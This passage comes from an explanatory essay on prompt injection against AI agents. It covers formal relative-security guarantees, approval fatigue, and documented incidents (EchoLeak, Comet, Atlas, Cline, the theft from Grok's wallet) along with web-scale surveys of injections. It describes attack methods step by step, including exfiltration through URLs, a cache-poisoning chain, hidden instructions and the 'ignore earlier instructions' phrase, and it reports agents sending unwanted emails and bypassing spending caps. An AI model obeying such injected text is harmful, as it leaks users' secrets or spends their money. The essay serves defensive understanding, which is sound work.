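The classic standard for keeping secrets is *noninterference*, which requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the secret. This standard is too strict for many useful agents. If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, what outsiders see must depend on her calendar.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a more forgiving standard. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan, under the same restrictions, but never obeys outside text. Take two possible values of a secret, s₁ and s₂. An agent leaks the difference between them if the attacker can send it the same emails in both cases and see different results. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, for every such pair,

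real agent leaks (s₁, s₂) ⟹ reference agent leaks (s₁, s₂)

The standard allows a leak if some email would make the reference agent leak the same information, even if it isn't the email the attacker sent. If an attacker's email tricks Alice's assistant into sending her calendar, the assistant still meets the standard, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets a password reset code out of the assistant, the assistant fails, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

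Dongol illustrates the remedy with two versions of an agent that summarises email. The *Leaky Summariser* looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, which the task doesn't require. An attacker sends an email with an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number added to the address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can read the number in the site's records. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the leak comes entirely from the injection.

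The *Fenced Summariser* follows the same plan, but a program called a monitor stops it from fetching pages once it reads the email. The model may still request the attacker's page, but the monitor blocks the request, so Alice gets her summary without the attacker receiving anything.

Dongol proves that, for every plan, the agent is relatively secure if the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. This holds whatever the attacker writes and however readily the model follows it. The real agent differs from the reference agent only in making extra requests, all of which the monitor silently refuses. The reference agent can wait during each refused request, and then both continue with the same plan, so the attacker sees the same messages from both.

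An agent that has read both the attacker's email and a secret can send the secret out until the monitor revokes its tools. Revoking them after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret is still too late if the agent remembers something private from an earlier session.

Isabelle, a proof checker, verified the theorem and the other results, which take up about 31,600 lines. AI models helped to write the proofs. Isabelle can't check whether the definitions describe a real agent, and the theorem needs several assumptions:

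- The planner writes the plan before reading any untrusted content, and trusted software carries it out.
- The model can reach its tools and outside text only through the monitor.
- The attacker can see the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any sign of a refused request.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.

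The last assumption is the least realistic, because a model that is refused may well try something else. Researchers originally developed relative security to study attacks such as Spectre. Dongol's theorem, like the safety proof for seL4, does not account for timing.

The standard can be too weak. Suppose an agent's normal job is to tell outsiders whether their guess at a secret number is right, and an injection makes it reveal the number. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible numbers, an outsider could already have told them apart with the right guess. Dongol defines a stricter version that this agent fails and fenced agents meet.

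Dongol's work covers only leaks, so it does not address an attacker who makes an agent delete a file or mark an email about a deadline as read. It also leaves out agents that choose each step as they go, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Many general-purpose agents work this way, including the one that summarised Maya's email.

### Tasks that need the forbidden combination

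Limiting what the summariser may do doesn't hinder it, because it never needed to fetch a page. But to reply to Maya's landlord, the agent has to send an email after reading one. If the monitor revokes the email tool, it prevents both the attack and the reply. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent can't send the email either. Dongol points out that even a monitor that refuses every request would satisfy relative security.

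Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant should rarely need to choose its actions based on outside text, so a sufficiently flexible plan would handle most requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that people often want an agent to act on what it learns, such as a genuine approval for a refund.

Each view fits some of Maya's requests. "Send my landlord the insurance certificate" names the recipient and the document, so the agent doesn't need to read the email. "Deal with the plumber's email" lets the email determine almost everything the agent does. People want agents largely so that they can give the second kind of instruction, and it is much harder to protect.

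### Asking the user

When a task needs all three abilities on Meta's list, the usual safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before it does anything important. How much this helps depends on what the user approves.

Dongol describes an agent that asks Alice to approve a reply, and a monitor that then allows one email. If an injection makes the model email her private data first, the monitor allows it because Alice has approved one email. It then blocks her real reply because the approval has been used. If Alice instead approves the exact message, the injection can't make the model send any other words.

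Exact approval works only if the user reads carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking a message is fairly easy on a computer but harder through a voice assistant, and that even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in invisible characters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses another problem, which is that a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful one. For example, Maya might let her agent share an empty folder with a stranger, and a week later let it move her tax return into that folder.

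People also tire of being asked for approval, as Dean and colleagues predicted for Java applets in 1996. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched off the prompts to avoid hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, some also among the 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain anything.

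A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. A system that learned from such a record would grant more and more permissions to an agent that nobody was checking.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic LLM reviewer that they could not inspect or control. The reviewer saves users effort, but an attacker may be able to fool it as well as the agent. The 21 research proposals that the paper surveyed had other gaps. For example, none included a proof that its software enforced permissions correctly.

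Information-flow control can make approval more useful by requiring it only when the labels show a possible danger. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested this on AgentDojo with agents running OpenAI's o3-mini model. They counted the approvals each agent needed across the tasks it completed. An agent that asked for approval before every important action needed about 48. One that asked only when an action broke the information-flow policy needed about 32, and FIDES, a Microsoft system that also hides untrusted text from the planning model, needed about 19.

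The researchers then built Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24% for the agent that always asked. Most of the tasks that the always-asking agent couldn't finish alone were therefore not inherently dangerous. That agent had to ask because it couldn't tell risky actions from safe ones.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once. This reduces fatigue but makes a mistake more harmful, because if the user misses an attacker's hidden instruction, the attacker benefits from that trust for everything that follows.

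### Agents that can have guarantees

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They propose building narrower agents on the principle that untrusted input, once read, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

A shop's chatbot can meet this standard if it only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending customers a link to their last order, and never reads the results. Attackers can't manipulate it through data it doesn't read. But it can't do anything its developers didn't think of, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes LLMs attractive.

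Agents can also process large numbers of untrusted documents. Suppose Maya wants to send this month's invoices to her accountant. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software then attaches the files marked yes. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the accountant, but could do the same with a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect the other files or change the recipient.

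An agent that only summarises email can have a strong guarantee against data theft if it has no way to send anything out, even by loading a picture from the web.

An agent can also send messages if the user's request specifies the recipient and the source of the information. "Send today's schedule to my boss" specifies both before the agent opens the calendar. Someone who plants text in a calendar invitation can change what the boss reads, but can't add a recipient.

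These guarantees depend on the developer knowing in advance which tools a task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls it an open problem to guarantee that an agent has only the access its task requires. A developer can work out the required access once for a fixed job such as sorting invoices, but if the agent will do whatever Maya asks next, someone has to work it out again for every request, and her request may not contain enough information to do so. For example, if she asks the agent to give her landlord whatever the email asks for, it can safely prepare a draft, but Maya has to check the attachment before it goes out.

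## How agents were deployed despite the warnings

Companies released agents without waiting for such guarantees. Most of those released since the start of 2025 are general-purpose agents that read strangers' text, hold private data and can act on both.

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, to its highest-paying American subscribers. AI browsers, which have a built-in agent, came next. Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet in July and OpenAI released Atlas in October, according to Forcepoint's *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*. In August 2025 Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome, an add-on for Google's browser, with 1,000 subscribers, and disclosed that 11.2% of attacks in its own tests still succeeded. It then improved its filters and opened the add-on to all paying customers in December.

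Office workers mostly encountered agents through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email, files and chats. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats in January 2026. Programmers started using agents that write code and run commands, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in the first half of 2025. The maker of Cline, an open-source coding agent, reports 11 million users on its website.

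In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with fewer restrictions than most. People run it on their own computers, connect it to their email and files, and control it through apps such as WhatsApp. By the end of January 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Counts of stars and paid Copilot seats are better evidence of interest than of use, because people can star a program without using it and a paid seat may sit idle.

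### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to that email, instructions hidden in the message could make Copilot leak confidential information through the web address of a picture, as in Bargury's attack on ChatGPT. Anything Copilot could search was at risk, and the email got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim disclosed it and said the flaw had affected no customers.

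Two months later Brave, which makes a competing browser, described a flaw in Comet. Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the tester's email address, requested a login code for the tester's Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and the code on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the account. The same-origin policy didn't help, because Comet could move between sites as its user could. Perplexity issued a fix, but Brave later found it incomplete.

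A few days after Atlas was released, the security company NeuralTrust showed that the browser could mistake a malformed web address for an order from the user. In November 2025, Cato Networks revealed HashJack, an attack that hides instructions at the end of a genuine site's web address. An AI browser that follows them may show the user a phishing link or leak data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

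OpenAI found another flaw in Atlas by training a model to attack it. The attacking model placed an email in a test inbox with instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and had released it to all Atlas users by the time it published the example in December 2025.

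Banks have also added assistants to their apps. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on Bunq, a Dutch bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a two-cent transfer with instructions in its description field. When the recipient asked the assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. Both testers work for Blue41, a company that sells protection against such attacks and helped Bunq secure the assistant.

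None of these demonstrations is known to have cost a customer anything.

### The attack on Cline

The best-documented real attack of 2026 started with a bug report. In December 2025 Cline's developers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the reports that people filed on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on a temporary machine. It had no permission to change Cline's code, but Cline's *Post-mortem* explains how an attacker could get round that:

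1. The attacker files a report whose title contains instructions, and the agent runs the attacker's commands.
2. The commands flood a store of temporary files that the machine shares with Cline's nightly release process. GitHub deletes the older files to make room, and the attacker puts altered ones in their place.
3. The release process loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, which can then copy the secret keys that Cline uses to publish new versions.

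Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its keys. But someone deleted the wrong key for npm, the service programmers use to install Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one working.

On 17 February someone used that key to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw. It was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. An investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attacker had spotted Khan's test of the weakness before he published it, and had copied it.

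Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data, and OpenClaw is not malicious in itself. Users avoided worse harm because the attacker chose to install it. The attacker could have used the same key to deliver a program that stole users' passwords.

Cline has stopped using AI to sort bug reports and says any future automation will have read-only access and be unable to run commands. It has also replaced its long-lived npm keys and stopped sharing temporary files with the release process. Cline concedes in its post-mortem that the original set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the power to run commands. The attack began with prompt injection, but it also needed a shared file store and a key that Cline thought it had deleted. Ordinary security measures could have stopped it at either point.

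### Theft from Grok's wallet

In May 2026 someone used prompt injection to steal money in an attack involving Grok and Bankrbot, two bots on the social network X. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people on X. Bankrbot trades cryptocurrency for people who post orders, and it automatically creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, including Grok's.

The wallet also held a digital membership token that expanded its ability to make transfers, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that the attacker had given it the token. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok treated the message as an instruction to transfer funds, and Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. The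 OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000.

ThreatCluster also reports that the attacker returned 80% of the money after being identified. If so, the lasting loss was between $30,000 and $40,000. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or key, because Bankrbot accepted Grok's public posts as authority to spend, and any stranger could influence what Grok posted.

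### Injections on the live web

A stranger can also put instructions on a web page for any agent that happens to read it. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague measured how common this is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had collected in October 2025 for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then checked the matches to exclude articles that merely discussed prompt injection.

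The researchers found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, spread over 285 sites. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections. To study the injections' purposes, the researchers added examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. Some injections had more than one purpose.

| Aim | Injections | Typical example |
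|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal details | 4,093 | Don't train on this page |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task for another |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal the system's instructions |

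Most of the people who put these injections in web pages are not thieves, and many run websites and resent AI companies' programs for copying their pages. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Two-thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then.

The injections were usually crude, and Khodayari and colleagues found that they seldom worked. The researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the injections 3.9% of the time when given only a page's text, and 1.1% of the time when given the underlying code, which can show that an instruction is hidden. However, some models failed to produce a summary from the code because it was too long. The tests measured changes to a summary, not whether an agent would send an email or spend money.

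Google ran a similar search and also found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few sites contained commands to delete every file on the reader's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. The number of malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

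Large companies have tried the technique too. In December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud was answering some of his agent's routine requests with a demand for his computer's login name and internet address, along with the agent's task and instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a defence against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

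### Criminals' attempts

Clearer criminal attempts appeared in the second half of 2026. In July the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). By August criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). In October another security company, Barracuda, described phishing emails written to fool both people and their AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

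*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that Sublime Security saw on 22 October, sent mainly to companies' financial controllers. They asked for about $88,000 on a fake invoice, offered a 10% discount that was about to expire, and included forged earlier messages from the company's own chief executive or co-founder. They also contained an instruction for AI assistants, hidden in tiny white type and in characters that don't appear on the screen. The emails are evidence that someone tried to fool an agent, but don't show whether any agent obeyed.

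### Advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, recommended that companies block AI browsers for the time being. It objected that the default settings "prioritize user experience over security". It was also worried about prompt injection, leaks of company data, agents booking the wrong flights, and employees having agents complete their security training. It thought organisations with little tolerance for risk might have to keep the block for longer. HKU's *Gartner* (2025), a notice from the University of Hong Kong's data-protection office, passed on the advice.

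Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 agreed that the risks were poorly understood, but told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last. He recommended that companies assess each AI service and decide how much risk to accept.

Official advice has mostly been narrower than Gartner's. In its warning that month, Britain's NCSC asked designers to limit what a fooled agent could do. In February 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority advised against using OpenClaw on computers that hold sensitive data, and China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose their owners to attack.

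Vendors have responded with their own warnings and default limits. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. It also recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites when the task allows, and giving it a specific job instead of telling it to deal with an inbox as it sees fit. Google pays outside researchers who report serious flaws in its AI products.

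Default limits don't always hold. In July 2026 the security company Manifold showed that any other browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking", according to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026). The cause was an ordinary software flaw, not a prompt injection. In tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted caps on spending, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A spending cap is safer if the bank enforces it and the agent can't change it.

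### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Online shopping survived fraud partly because the law and the card companies settled who would pay for the losses. It is much less clear who would pay if a stranger tricked Maya's agent into emptying her account.

In the United States, banks must refund most of the money from an unauthorised electronic transfer if the customer reports it promptly. But if customers give someone else the means to use their account, the bank can generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells it they no longer are. It is unsettled whether this exception covers a customer's agent acting on a thief's orders. The question is becoming urgent because large banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, have found customers' agents using their accounts. Most had logged in with the customer's details, according to pwn.watch's *Major U.S. banks detect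 unauthorized third-party AI agents inside customer accounts* (2026), which relays a report by Axios.

A bank that runs an agent itself can less easily deny responsibility for the agent's failures. Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, which sells a platform for agents, said in an interview that banks stay accountable when their agents fail and that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). McNeil's company benefits if responsibility rests with its customers, but his admission about injections does not help its sales.

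New EU rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make software companies liable when defective products injure consumers, damage their property or destroy their personal data, but not when the loss is purely financial. Maya might have a claim if a hijacked agent deleted her family photos, but not if it sent her savings to a thief. She would also have to show that the agent was defective, and the company could reply that no agent on the market resists every attack. People who use OpenClaw have even less recourse because its open-source licence disclaims liability.

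### The argument over managed risk

Vendors argue that agents are useful because they can work with the same websites and data as their users, so removing all the risk would remove most of the benefit. OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before criminals do. It searches for them with an attacking model that has a great deal of computing power and access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

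Critics reply that vendors collect the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. OpenAI advises users to check each confirmation carefully and to word their requests narrowly, which uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Those users at least chose the agent, but the people who installed the altered version of Cline had no say in whether an AI could read strangers' bug reports and run commands. Maya's friends also never agreed to let an agent read the private emails they sent her.

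I find the vendors' case convincing when the user understands the risk, can limit what the agent can access and would bear any loss. It is much weaker when bystanders would bear the loss, because neither the vendor nor the user then has enough reason to prevent it.

### Why so little harm is known

The known losses are small for products with millions of users. The theft from Grok's wallet cost at most $200,000 before the reported repayment, and the attack on Cline installed an unwanted program on thousands of computers.

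The true total could be much higher. A hijacked agent acts through its user's account, so the records may look as if the user sent the email or made the payment. If a financial controller pays a fake invoice, investigators may never ask whether the email fooled the person or the assistant that summarised it. Some incidents became known only because outsiders could see them. The altered version of Cline was public, and Alibaba Cloud explained its prompts after a customer posted about them. An attack inside a company's email system might leave nothing for outsiders to find.

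The web searches have similar gaps. They missed most social media and all private email, and they relied on known phrases to find injections. A website can also show an injection to AI agents but send the archive a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum.

Criminals may also have had little reason to use injections so far. Google points out that, until recently, a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful task reliably. Agents are now more capable, and attackers can use AI to prepare attacks more cheaply, so Google expects injections to become more numerous and more sophisticated.
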